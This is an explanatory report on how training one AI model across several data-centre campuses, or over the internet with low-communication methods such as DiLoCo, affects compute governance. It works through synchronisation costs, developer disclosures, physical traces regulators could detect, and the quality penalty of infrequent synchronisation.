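# How splitting AI training across several data-centre campuses affects compute oversight and verification

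## Why oversight came to rely on large clusters, and what distributed training means

Distributed training means training one AI model on chips at several distant sites, with a single organisation coordinating the work. Some of the companies that build the largest models now train this way, mainly because it is hard to find enough electricity in one place. This affects AI oversight because many laws and proposals assume that a developer gathers all the chips for a large model in one identifiable facility, where officials can find and measure them. This kind of oversight is called compute governance, where "compute" means computing power.

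### Training runs, clusters and campuses

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts. During a training run the chips process a batch of data, work out a small change to the weights that would fit that batch better, and exchange their results so that every copy of the model changes in the same way. Then they start on the next batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the number of such updates at about 235,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in the field.)

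The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second, and the two relate as distance does to speed:

total FLOP = peak FLOP/s × share of the peak actually achieved × seconds of training

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical cluster that draws 10 gigawatts (GW) of power. It would hold about 3.7 million chips with a combined peak of 2 × 10²² FLOP/s. Running at 30% of that peak for 100 days, it would perform about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of at the time.

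A cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one job. A campus is one or more data-centre buildings on a single site, usually with a shared power supply. A cluster often coincides with a campus, but this definition doesn't require it to, and official and scholarly usage differ on the point. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) applies the word "cluster" to any compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. The cluster-reporting rule in US Executive Order 14110 covered only clusters inside a single data centre. President Biden signed the order in 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

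Developers kept their training chips close together because the chips have to exchange results quickly. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of the company's cloud business, explains that each chip works on its own slice of the data but has to share its results with all the others, so if any part of that exchange is slow, the rest of the chips sit idle. Short, fast cables reduce the wait, and Microsoft built its Atlanta data centre with two storeys to pack the chips closer together. Longer distances slow the exchange. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that every extra connection adds a fixed delay, and that signals in optical fibre travel at only two-thirds of the speed of light.

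Besides being faster, a single site has fewer links that can fail and needs less elaborate software for scheduling and saving progress. Epoch AI points out that it is also the safer choice for future training methods, because a method that works across scattered sites will also work in one building, while one that needs constant heavy communication may work only in one building.

### Compute as a handle for governance

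The standard case for regulating AI through compute dates from 2024, when Sastry and colleagues compared compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other inputs to an AI model. They rated compute high on four properties and rated no other input high on any of them.

A cluster's size makes it detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, draws more than 25 megawatts (MW), excluding networking, storage and cooling. A large data centre can cover the area of several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and its builder needs permits and an allocation of power. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 MW existed in 2023.

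Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Unlike a published algorithm, which can be copied endlessly, a chip busy with one job cannot do another at the same time. Quantifiability means that officials can count chips and look up how fast each one is. The last property is the supply chain's concentration in a few companies. According to figures available in 2024, Nvidia designed over 90% of data-centre graphics chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, built the lithography machines that TSMC depended on.

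The argument had caveats from the start. Finding a data centre does not reveal which models are inside it, and Sastry and colleagues wrote that compute governance works better when a large amount of compute requires a large data centre. Large facilities are easier to spot, rarer, more expensive to build, and more likely to host the biggest training runs. They warned that training spread over many data centres might undermine detectability if it became practical. Two years later, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, restated the case in terms of detectability, excludability and quantifiability, and listed distributed training methods among the principal threats to it.

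### Which properties need a single site

The threat is uneven, because the four properties do not all rest on the same facts.

Concentration arises in chip design and manufacture, before anyone decides where the chips will go, so it does not depend on the number of sites. Ownership of the finished chips can also stay limited to a few companies as sites multiply. The compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centres able to supply the compute for a frontier model, even counting several locations together. Excludability depends on who holds the chips, so it survives when one company spreads its own chips over several campuses. It weakens when the chips belong to many contributors, because a regulator who wants to stop a run must then reach many owners.

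Quantifiability has two meanings, and they come apart here. A count of chips gives the same total wherever the chips stand. A count at one site, however, sets a ceiling on the size of a run only if the run stays at that site. If sites 1 to n have peak rates R₁ to Rₙ, and the chips achieve a share u of their peak over a time t, the ceiling is

u × t × (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ)

and an inspector who knows only R₁ can badly underestimate it. Epoch AI's imaginary 10 GW cluster consists of 23 sites. An average one among them could complete a run of about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, less than a twentieth of what the linked sites could do together. The total for a finished model is harder still to check from outside. Ansari observes that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of verifying them.

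Detectability is the property most closely tied to a single site, but splitting a run does not eliminate it. Each of the 23 sites in the example would have between 300 and 800 MW of power available, enough to put it in the top class of data centres in 2023, and would be easy to find. However, an observer looking at any one site could not tell that it was one of 23 being used to train the same model. If the sites were small enough, the buildings themselves would no longer stand out.

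Looking only at the largest facility in any case missed most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the largest data centres each held about 300,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would supply the same capacity). The world total was about 15.7 million, so each of these sites had less than 2% of it.

### Distributed and decentralised training

Writers often use "distributed" and "decentralised" as if they meant the same. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, proposed keeping them apart. In their usage, distributed training takes place across physically distant pools of compute under a central coordinating entity. Decentralised training draws on compute that a community contributes, with no central coordinator. They arrange the possibilities by the number of parties who contribute compute and the number of places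 where it stands:

| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Centralised training, for example xAI's Grok 3 | Distributed training, for example OpenAI's GPT-4.5 |
| Many parties | A hypothetical case with no known example | Decentralised training, for example INTELLECT-1 |

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on chips that contributors supplied from several continents. The model also illustrates a mismatch between the table, which counts contributors, and the definition of decentralised training, which requires that there be no coordinator. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised. In practice, "decentralised" describes many parties pooling their chips, usually over the public internet, with varying degrees of central direction.

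A more recent case falls into the gap. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes how three US nuclear weapons laboratories jointly continued the training of Llama models, the largest with 70 billion weights, on their own supercomputers. In the set-up it describes, a central server combines the results, and the model's weights cross the network while each laboratory's raw data stays where it is. The project is decentralised according to the table, because it has three contributors in three places, but distributed according to the definitions, because it has a coordinator. Whether there is a coordinator seems the better test for oversight, because a regulator can question the coordinator about the size and purpose of the run, however many institutions own the machines.

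Terminology varies between sources. Epoch AI and Transformer both use "decentralized" when a single company links its own data centres, which Kryś and colleagues call distributed training.

### Three physical arrangements

Who takes part is one question and how the machines connect is another. Three arrangements cover most of what developers do or propose.

The mildest form of distributed training is a run across adjacent buildings. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings. An inspector would still find the whole run in one neighbourhood. The limits of this category are unclear, since companies also build regional groups of data centres. Kryś and colleagues describe a Google group in Iowa and Nebraska that spans about 100 km.

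A larger step is to connect distant campuses with dedicated fibre, which a company reserves for traffic between its own sites so that training data does not compete with ordinary internet traffic. The best-known pair is Microsoft's Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles and five states apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft runs them as one system and plans to add more sites. Smaller firms have begun to sell similar systems. In October 2026, WhiteFibre launched a product that joins two data centres 83 km apart and presents them to customers as one cluster. The data-centre operator QTS provides the buildings and the network company Zayo provides the fibre, according to Lagonsin's *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (2026). One training job on that cluster could therefore involve four different companies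 as landlord, fibre supplier, cloud provider and customer.

The most dispersed form of distributed training links small sites over the public internet, as INTELLECT-1 did. Connections are slow, and participants may come and go. Epoch AI estimates that the largest models pre-trained this way by the end of 2025 used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models. That gap matters a good deal for oversight. Epoch AI considers compute as easy to track in a larger number of big data centres linked by dedicated fibre as in a few huge ones, because only a handful of companies can afford either. It expects regulators to struggle if training a frontier model on thousands of scattered computers ever becomes practical.

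### Why developers split runs

For large companies, the main reason to split training across campuses is power. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects that the power needed for frontier training will probably grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 each year, which would bring the largest runs to between 4 and 16 GW by 2030. Few places can supply that much. When Epoch AI searched for American gas power plants with spare capacity, the best site it found had about 800 MW. New grid connections above 200 MW took more than 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build for a single large customer that might go bankrupt or need less power than planned.

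A training job also doesn't always get a site's full power supply. *PowerScale* (2026), a paper on scheduling training around available electricity, models the power left for training as the site's rated capacity minus the power its other workloads are using at that moment. When the remainder falls, some of the chips have to slow down or stop. The paper concludes that no single site can reliably sustain large-scale training.

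Large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025). Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, also reports that limits on power and cooling are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centres. Microsoft has an interest in promoting this view because it has already paid for the network it describes. Epoch AI, which has no such interest, takes the more guarded view that companies would still prefer one giant campus where they can get it, and will link several when they cannot. The developer Crusoe was building a campus in Wyoming that it said could grow to 10 GW. Large single sites are therefore likely to persist alongside linked ones.

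Groups that train over the internet have other motives, which Kryś and colleagues describe as mainly ideological. These groups are committed to open-source models and want to prevent control of AI from concentrating in a few companies. Avoiding regulation is not the main reason for splitting a run in either case, but someone could use the same techniques to divide a job among providers and stay under a reporting threshold.

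What a regulator would notice about a split training run depends on whether the oversight mechanism counts sites, chips, companies or runs. In Epoch AI's 10 GW example, a register of sites would list 23 separate facilities, none of them large enough for the whole job. A chip registry would list 3.7 million chips, and a list of companies might show a single owner. Only a record of training runs would show the most important fact, that one model was trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

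## How large campuses train one model over dedicated fibre

Campuses training one model usually divide the training data between them, a method called data parallelism. Each campus holds a complete copy of the model. After every batch, the campuses exchange data to make their copies match again, a step called synchronisation, before starting the next batch. Whether distant campuses can train together depends mainly on how long synchronisation takes.

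### One training step

A single step has four parts:

1. The campuses divide a batch of data in proportion to their computing capacity, so that they all finish at about the same time.
2. Each campus runs its share through its copy of the model and calculates a gradient. This is a list with one number for every weight, showing in which direction and how strongly to adjust that weight.
3. The campuses exchange their gradients and average them.
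4. Each campus applies the averaged gradient to its own copy, which makes all the copies identical again.

Suppose that campus i processes bᵢ of the B tokens in a batch (a token is a word or part of a word) and that gᵢ is its average gradient over those tokens. The combined gradient is then

g = (b₁/B) × g₁ + (b₂/B) × g₂ + … + (bₙ/B) × gₙ

Apart from rounding, this is the gradient that one campus would have calculated from the whole batch. Splitting the data changes how long a step takes but not what the model learns from it, so an inspector probably couldn't tell from the finished weights how many campuses took part.

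Inside a campus, engineers also divide up the model. In tensor parallelism, several chips share one matrix multiplication, and in pipeline parallelism, different chips handle different layers. Tensor parallelism requires chips to exchange partial results many times within a step, which would be very slow over a long link. Nvidia, which added multi-site training to its NeMo software in 2025, therefore keeps tensor parallelism inside each data centre and uses data or pipeline parallelism between data centres.

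Nvidia's software also cuts long-distance traffic by combining gradients in three stages. The chips in each data centre first add up their gradients, which leaves each chip with the total for one portion of the weights. The data centres then exchange and combine these totals over the long link, and the chips in each data centre share the results among themselves. The link carries one combined gradient per site instead of one from every group of chips.

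The time this takes is roughly

synchronisation time ≈ network latency + data sent ÷ bandwidth

Latency is the time a signal takes to travel down the fibre and through the equipment along the way. It grows by about 5 microseconds per kilometre, and adding bandwidth doesn't reduce it. Transmitting the gradient takes additional time, which grows with the number of weights in the model and shrinks as a company adds bandwidth.

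The total exchange time must be small compared with the time the chips spend calculating on each batch. Epoch AI sets the limit at 5%, so a 100-day run would take at most 105 days even if every chip sat idle during every exchange. In practice, the chips can often calculate and exchange gradients at the same time, because the gradients for the model's last layers are ready before those for its first layers.

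An ordinary internet connection is far too slow to pass this test. Epoch AI calculates that a site with a business line of 10 gigabits per second and a latency of 100 milliseconds could send the gradient of a model with about 560 million weights in one second. DeepSeek-V3 has more than a thousand times as many weights. Companies that link large campuses therefore use dedicated fibre.

### A worked example at 10 gigawatts

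Epoch AI's hypothetical 10 GW cluster has 23 sites between Illinois, Philadelphia and Georgia. They lie next to gas power plants with spare capacity, and a 4,800 km ring of fibre joins them. Epoch AI imagines using the cluster to train a model with 72 trillion weights, 4 trillion of them active for any one token, on 2,000 trillion tokens. Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew, had 2 trillion weights.

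The timing works out as follows, with data measured in petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits):

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Extrapolation from published research | 1.1 billion tokens |
| Number of updates | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion | About 1.8 million |
| Time per batch | 100 days ÷ 1.8 million | About 4.8 seconds |
| Size of the gradient | 72 trillion weights × 16 bits | About 1.15 petabits |
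| Transmission time | 1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second | About 190 ms |
| Latency | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km | 24 ms |
| Synchronisation time | 190 ms + 24 ms | About 220 ms |

Synchronisation would therefore take a little less than 5% as long as the calculation. Each site passes partial sums to its two neighbours, and the sites divide the gradient into portions so that every link stays busy. The number of sites hardly affects the synchronisation time, because each link carries about one full gradient's worth of data in each direction whether the ring has 5 sites or 23. An extra site adds only about 28 microseconds for its switches, plus the delay of any extra fibre.

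The network would also be cheap compared with the data centres and their servers. Burying the cable would cost about $53,000 per kilometre and the fibre another $6,700, or roughly $290 million for the whole ring. Each site would need about 240 optical switches at around $20,000 each, which adds $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than 1% of the $90 billion that Epoch AI estimates for constructing the data centres, and the servers would cost another $150 billion.

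Some of Epoch AI's assumptions make training across campuses look harder than it would be. Epoch AI assumes that calculation and synchronisation never overlap, and that the whole cluster is used for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. A real developer would use much of the compute for generating synthetic data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Both are easier to spread across sites than pre-training.

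Epoch AI's other assumptions are optimistic. It assumes that engineers can already coordinate hundreds of thousands of chips within each site, and it acknowledges that these particular power plants probably could not spare so much capacity. Getting permits for a cable across many states would also be complicated.

The example depends most on the assumption that very large batches work well for very large models. Epoch AI extrapolates this from research in which the largest useful batch grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data. DeepSeek-V3's largest batches had 63 million tokens. If the model in the example also needed batches that small, the cluster would finish each one in under 0.3 seconds, and a 0.22-second exchange would be a serious burden. Extra bandwidth would shorten the exchange, but the 24 ms latency would remain, and that alone would exceed the 5% limit.

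The assumed bandwidth looks less extreme than it did in 2025. Epoch AI itself called 6 petabits per second "mind-boggling" and noted that MAREA, a transatlantic cable, carries only a thirtieth as much. But Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a network layer designed to carry 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of data-centre regions. Such bandwidth is still harder to achieve across an ocean. Meta is planning a cable between France and the United States that *Inside Petal* (Rivera Hartling, Pecci and Mitchell, 2026) describes as the first to offer petabit capacity over such a distance.

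Even with such favourable figures for linking campuses, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get them, and predicts that these will reach up to about a gigawatt. For clusters above 10 GW, it expects companies to link sites that range from hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

### What developers have built and trained

It is easier to show that a network could support training one model across several campuses than to show that a developer has trained a frontier model that way. Companies advertise their networks in detail but usually say much less about where they trained a particular model.

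Google has the longest record of training one model across data centres. For Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, it combined pods of 4,096 of its own AI chips, called TPUs, from several data centres. The technical report *Gemini* (2023) says that Google divided the model among the chips within each pod and the data between pods, and that the pods synchronised at every step. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a later model trained in the same way on pods of 8,960 newer chips, again in several data centres.

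*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy et al., 2026) reports a "goodput" of 93% for the Gemini 2.5 run, compared with 97% for Gemini 1.0. Goodput is the share of normal training progress that remains after time lost to errors and failures. The difference can't be attributed to the distance between data centres, because the later run was larger and used different chips, and Google had split the earlier run between data centres too.

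"Several data centres" may mean several buildings on one campus. Epoch AI estimates from the likely size of the Gemini 2.5 run that it needed 2 to 20 pods, drawing 20 to 200 MW in total, and suspects that the pods were in two to four neighbouring buildings. If the power estimate is right, the whole run used less power than the smallest site in the 10 GW example.

OpenAI split the training of GPT-4.5 because, according to Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, the compute it needed "was not available as part of one cluster". He said this in an April 2025 discussion, which is quoted at length in *GPT-4.5*, a page of notes. In *Introducing GPT-4.5*, OpenAI credits "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers" in a statement that doesn't give their locations. Tootoonchian's remark supports the use of more than one cluster, but the clusters could have been next to each other or several states apart.

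The clearest long-distance measurement comes from a 2025 Nvidia test. Nvidia trained Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion weights, on 3,072 chips in one data centre in Chicago. It then repeated the run with half the chips in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. A signal took 21 ms to travel there and back. The two sites together trained at over 96% of the single site's speed, and the chips' use of their peak capacity fell from 51% to 49%.

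Nvidia sells the chips and the software, so it had a strong incentive to choose a favourable case. Even so, its test results include both distance and speed, which the Gemini and GPT-4.5 disclosures do not. The test's main limitation is its size, since the 10 GW example involves about 1,200 times as many chips. Nvidia forecasts that its technology could eventually link more than 500,000 chips in several data centres.

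Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are the most prominent attempt to train one model across distant campuses at full scale. Atlanta, the second site, opened in October 2025. The sites are 700 miles (about 1,100 km) apart. At 5 microseconds per kilometre, that distance would add about 11 ms to a round trip if the cable ran straight, which is well within the range that worked in Nvidia's test. Microsoft expects the network to support models with hundreds of trillions of weights.

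Both Microsoft announcements describe what the sites can do, but neither names a model that Microsoft or OpenAI has trained across the two. Microsoft executive Russinovich said that nobody had "really run into that problem yet" of having to train across regions, because nobody else had reached Microsoft's scale. Microsoft also says the network can shift many kinds of work between sites, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, so heavy traffic between Wisconsin and Atlanta does not prove that the two sites are synchronising one model.

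Microsoft's figure of 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre for the network may count every strand in a cable separately, as telecoms companies commonly do. If so, the total is too small for even one link of the capacity that Epoch AI assumed between Wisconsin and Atlanta, which would need about 240 strands over 700 miles, or about 168,000 strand-miles.

Meta has disclosed more about an actual frontier model, which it trained at one site. Its Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, has hundreds of thousands of chips in many buildings, including conventional data centres and quickly erected structures. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta used the cluster's first phase to train its Muse models, including its new frontier model, Muse Wonder. Meta plans to expand the cluster to about a million chips working synchronously.

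Prometheus also illustrates how easily synchronised training is interrupted, even without long links. Pre-training for Muse Wonder reached a goodput of just over 85%. Lee and colleagues report an average of about 47,000 chip-hours between interruptions, which later rose to more than 54,000. At the improved rate, a job using 100,000 chips would stop about once every half-hour, and one using a million would stop about every three minutes. Adding a distant second campus would expose the same job to that campus's failures and to those of the link.

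According to Meta, the networks inside Prometheus's buildings can typically send about 4.5 times as much data as the links to the aggregation layer of switches above them can carry. Engineers therefore have to keep most traffic local even on a single site, much as they would when training across campuses. The aggregation layer can also connect separate regions, so Meta could extend a training run beyond Ohio without designing a new kind of network.

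Google has disclosed less about its more recent models. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* states that the chips are TPUs and that training can be spread over multiple devices, but does not specify whether those devices are in one building or several. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* states that the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to the earlier card for its architecture.

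Suppliers expect more linked clusters. Shilov names Google, Cisco and Marvell among the companies pursuing "scale-across" networking, the industry's term for joining data centres in different places. None of the disclosures about Gemini, GPT-4.5 or Muse Wonder confirms that a developer has trained a frontier model on campuses hundreds of kilometres apart. Such runs may well have taken place, since Nvidia has demonstrated the method and Microsoft has built the network, but a regulator could not identify one from published statements.

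### Physical traces

Linked campuses are still large industrial sites that are easy to find in satellite images and building permits. Each also needs a grid connection or its own power plant, so utilities and grid operators know of the demand years in advance. A switch to AI training can be less obvious when it happens in existing buildings. Lee and colleagues note that the New Albany site was an ordinary data centre handling web traffic two years before Meta described Prometheus.

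A site's power use can also be a clue to the kind of work it is doing. Chips in a synchronised job calculate and wait in unison, so their power demand rises and falls together. Epoch AI puts these swings at up to hundreds of megawatts in large clusters. Two campuses training one model in step might therefore show matching swings. The pattern could be faint, however, because Microsoft and its partners already smooth out such swings to protect the grid.

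The fibre itself is harder to interpret. Burying a new route leaves construction permits and contracts, and a long route needs amplifiers at intervals. But all the fibre for one of Epoch AI's 6-petabit-per-second links would fit in a single standard 288-strand cable, so the trench would look like any other telecoms work. Companies can often avoid digging. Microsoft built part of its network from cables it had acquired years earlier, and WhiteFibre's two-site cluster runs over 12 strands of what Lagonsin calls "dark fibre", cable already in the ground that a customer lights with its own equipment. For dark fibre, the best evidence would be the fibre owner's contract.

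Current models don't need many strands. If WhiteFibre's 12 strands had the capacity per pair that Epoch AI assumes, they would provide about 0.3 petabits per second, a twentieth of the capacity of one link in the 10 GW example. That could still send a gradient the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about 35 ms.

High-capacity optical equipment is a more specific sign. Meta uses switches with up to 432 ports of 800 gigabits per second each, and a connection of 16 petabits per second would fill 20,000 such ports at each end. Long connections also need switches with unusually large memory buffers to avoid losing data while signals are in transit. Purchase records for this equipment could show which sites a company has linked and how much data they can exchange. Someone tapping the cable would learn little, because Meta encrypts the traffic.

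An official who knew a link's capacity could use the synchronisation formula to estimate the largest model that two campuses could synchronise after every batch. With 250 ms available and 24 ms lost to latency, the limit for a link of 6 petabits per second is about 85 trillion weights. This limit holds only if the campuses send a full gradient at every step, which methods such as DiLoCo make unnecessary.

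## Training with infrequent communication, and how far it has scaled

Sites that synchronise after every batch need a link with enough bandwidth for the size of the model they are training. They need far less bandwidth if each site trains alone for a while and they combine their results only occasionally. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind published in 2023.

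### One round of DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, divide a training run into rounds. Each round has four parts:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for H ordinary steps, called inner steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The result has one number per weight and records the accumulated change over all H steps.
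4. The sites average these changes and use the average to update the shared starting weights. This is the outer update, and the next round begins from the new weights.

If θ stands for the shared weights at the start of a round and θ₁ to θₙ for the weights that the n sites reach by the end of it, the average change is

Δ = (1/n) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₙ)]

The simplest outer update subtracts Δ from θ, which makes the new model the plain average of the sites' models. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, a standard technique that adds a fraction of earlier rounds' updates to the current one.

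The change each site accumulates between exchanges is the same size as a single gradient, so total traffic falls in proportion to the number of exchanges. In the main experiment, the sites trained for 64,000 steps and synchronised every 500 steps (H = 500), which meant 128 exchanges instead of 64,000. The same setting would cut DeepSeek-V3's 235,000 exchanges to 470.

Unlike synchronising after every batch, this procedure changes what the model learns, because the copies drift apart during each round. In the first tests, the drift did little harm. With eight workers training a model of 150 million weights, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary training with the same data and compute. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Lengthening the rounds from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. But the largest model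 in these tests had 400 million weights, very small by current standards.

Reducing communication 500-fold still isn't enough to make training over home internet connections practical. Epoch AI calculates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years to train if its sites exchanged full gradients after every batch at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Dividing that by 500 leaves about ten years.

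### Reducing the remaining traffic

Basic DiLoCo reduces the total data sent between sites but not the peak, because every site sends its full set of weight changes at once at the end of each round and then waits. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 refinement, divides the weights into fragments and synchronises them at different times. The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit, and merge the result a few steps later.

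The result can arrive only so late, because each site keeps changing its weights after sending them. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) cites a recommended maximum of five steps. In its own tests of a five-step overlap on a model of 1.5 billion weights, without dividing the weights into fragments, training broke down within about 900 steps. Sending the weights in fragments therefore seems to keep training stable as well as spreading out the traffic.

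Sites can also compress what they send. Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits, and sparsification sends only the largest changes. SparseLoCo, a descendant of DiLoCo, does both. From every block of 4,096 numbers it picks the 64 largest, which is one in 64. Each of these takes 14 bits (2 for the value and 12 for its position in the block) instead of the usual 32, so the total reduction is

64 × 32 ÷ 14 ≈ 146

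The sites record whatever they leave out and add it to later rounds, so small changes eventually reach the shared model. With rounds of 30 steps, the combined reduction in data sent is about 4,400-fold compared with sending a full gradient after every step.

Figures for the largest models still come from simulations. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) estimated the link speed at which chips training a DeepSeek-V3-sized model would spend half their time calculating. Ordinary training needed 324 gigabits per second, and DiLoCo with rounds of 100 steps needed 4.3.

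### Mixed chips and missing sites

In the versions described so far, all sites must complete each round together, so one slow or broken site delays the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026 (*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*), removes this dependence. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains continuously on its own data. A central program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors, collects one fragment of the model at a time from whichever learners are ready. It combines their versions, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data, and sends the updated fragment back.

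The syncer can go ahead with a single learner, but it waits a little longer for others if there is time to spare. That short wait turned out to matter. Google trained a model with 2 billion weights on eight learners that used two generations of its TPU chips, the slowest of them 18% slower than the fastest:

| Rule for the syncer | Useful chip time | Average text score | Average image score |
|---|---|---|---|
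| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Go ahead with one | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Go ahead with one after a short wait | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Google also simulated training on 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, which means some chip fails about every 26 seconds. Eight decoupled learners kept 88% of the cluster's time productive, compared with 58% for a conventional system that can continue on fewer chips after a failure. The physical experiments used thousands of chips, and the largest model in the published quality comparison had 9 billion weights.

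*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the method, reports a slightly larger run over real distances. Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centres can often get from existing connections. In a separate simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second where conventional training needed 198.

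These results weaken two clues that an inspector of linked campuses could use. The capacity of a link no longer sets a useful limit on the size of the model, and a company that doesn't need petabit fibre has no need to buy the specialised optical equipment that might reveal a connection. The set of participating sites can also change during a run. In one Google experiment, four learners ran throughout and up to twelve more joined for part of the time, which shortened training by 38%. An inspector who finds a site idle or busy with other work therefore can't conclude that it had no part in a run.

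Someone still has to operate the syncer, however, and it holds the current version of the whole model.

### The cost in model quality

Charles and colleagues made the most systematic measurements of how infrequent synchronisation affects loss, the error in predicting held-out text. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, both with ordinary training and with DiLoCo using one, two, four and eight replicas (separately trained copies), and tuned the settings for each case. Most DiLoCo runs synchronised every 30 steps.

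More replicas generally meant a higher loss, but the difference shrank as models grew. With eight replicas, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training at 35 million weights and 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With two replicas, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training at 2.4 billion weights.

Charles and colleagues fitted curves to these results and used them to choose the settings for models of 4 and 10 billion weights. They tested at most four replicas at those sizes. The curves imply that four replicas should have slightly outperformed ordinary training at 10 billion weights. In the actual run, the loss was 0.29% higher than with ordinary training, close to the 0.27% gap at 4 billion. Both gaps are small, but they suggest that the penalty may not disappear with scale.

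Small differences in loss can represent a lot of compute, because loss falls slowly as training runs grow. Epoch AI estimates from these results that going from one replica to eight has the same effect on loss as dividing compute by 1.5. For the largest model that Charles and colleagues trained with eight replicas, their curves suggest a factor closer to 1.3.

Epoch AI extends its estimate to 10,000 replicas, which would need about six times as much compute as centralised training to produce an equally good model. The calculation assumes that every eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the compute needed by 1.5. Since 10,000 is about 8^4.4, the total is 1.5^4.4, or roughly 6. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and nobody has trained a large model with nearly that many replicas. The original DiLoCo experiments went up to 64 replicas on a small model. Going from 16 to 64 used four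 times as much data and compute but gave a marginally worse perplexity, so extra replicas could stop being worthwhile well before 10,000.

The penalty is much smaller for a company with a few large campuses. The same rule gives a factor of about 1.8 for the 23 sites in Epoch AI's 10 GW example. Even that would cost more than it saved on cables, which would be a tiny part of the cost of those sites. A company that can get the fibre therefore has good reason to keep synchronising after every batch. Low-communication training is more attractive where fibre is slow to build, chips differ, or breakdowns are frequent.

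### Runs over long distances

Groups that pool chips over the internet have no dedicated fibre linking their machines. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on at most 14 machines with eight H100 chips each. The machines trained for 100 steps at a time, which took about 38 minutes, and then spent about 8 minutes synchronising, so the chips were calculating roughly 82% of the time.

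Chips spent considerably less time waiting during the training of Covenant-72B, a model seven times as large, with 72 billion weights. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that participants used SparseLoCo, trained for 20 minutes at a time and synchronised for an average of 70 seconds. Their chips were therefore calculating about 94.5% of the time.

Lidin and colleagues report connection speeds of at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, which looks too low. At 146-fold compression, each participant's update would be about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 20 of them at that speed would take around ten minutes. Either the connections were faster or much of the transfer happened outside the 70 seconds. The run is still good evidence that training over the internet works at this scale, but weaker evidence about how slow the connections can be.

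Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant-72B run, but each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. An average of 17 participants contributed to each round, with a maximum of 20, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. The run also relied on central components. A validator program scored the updates and chose which to include, using a blockchain to coordinate the participants, and the updates passed through storage provided by one company, Cloudflare.

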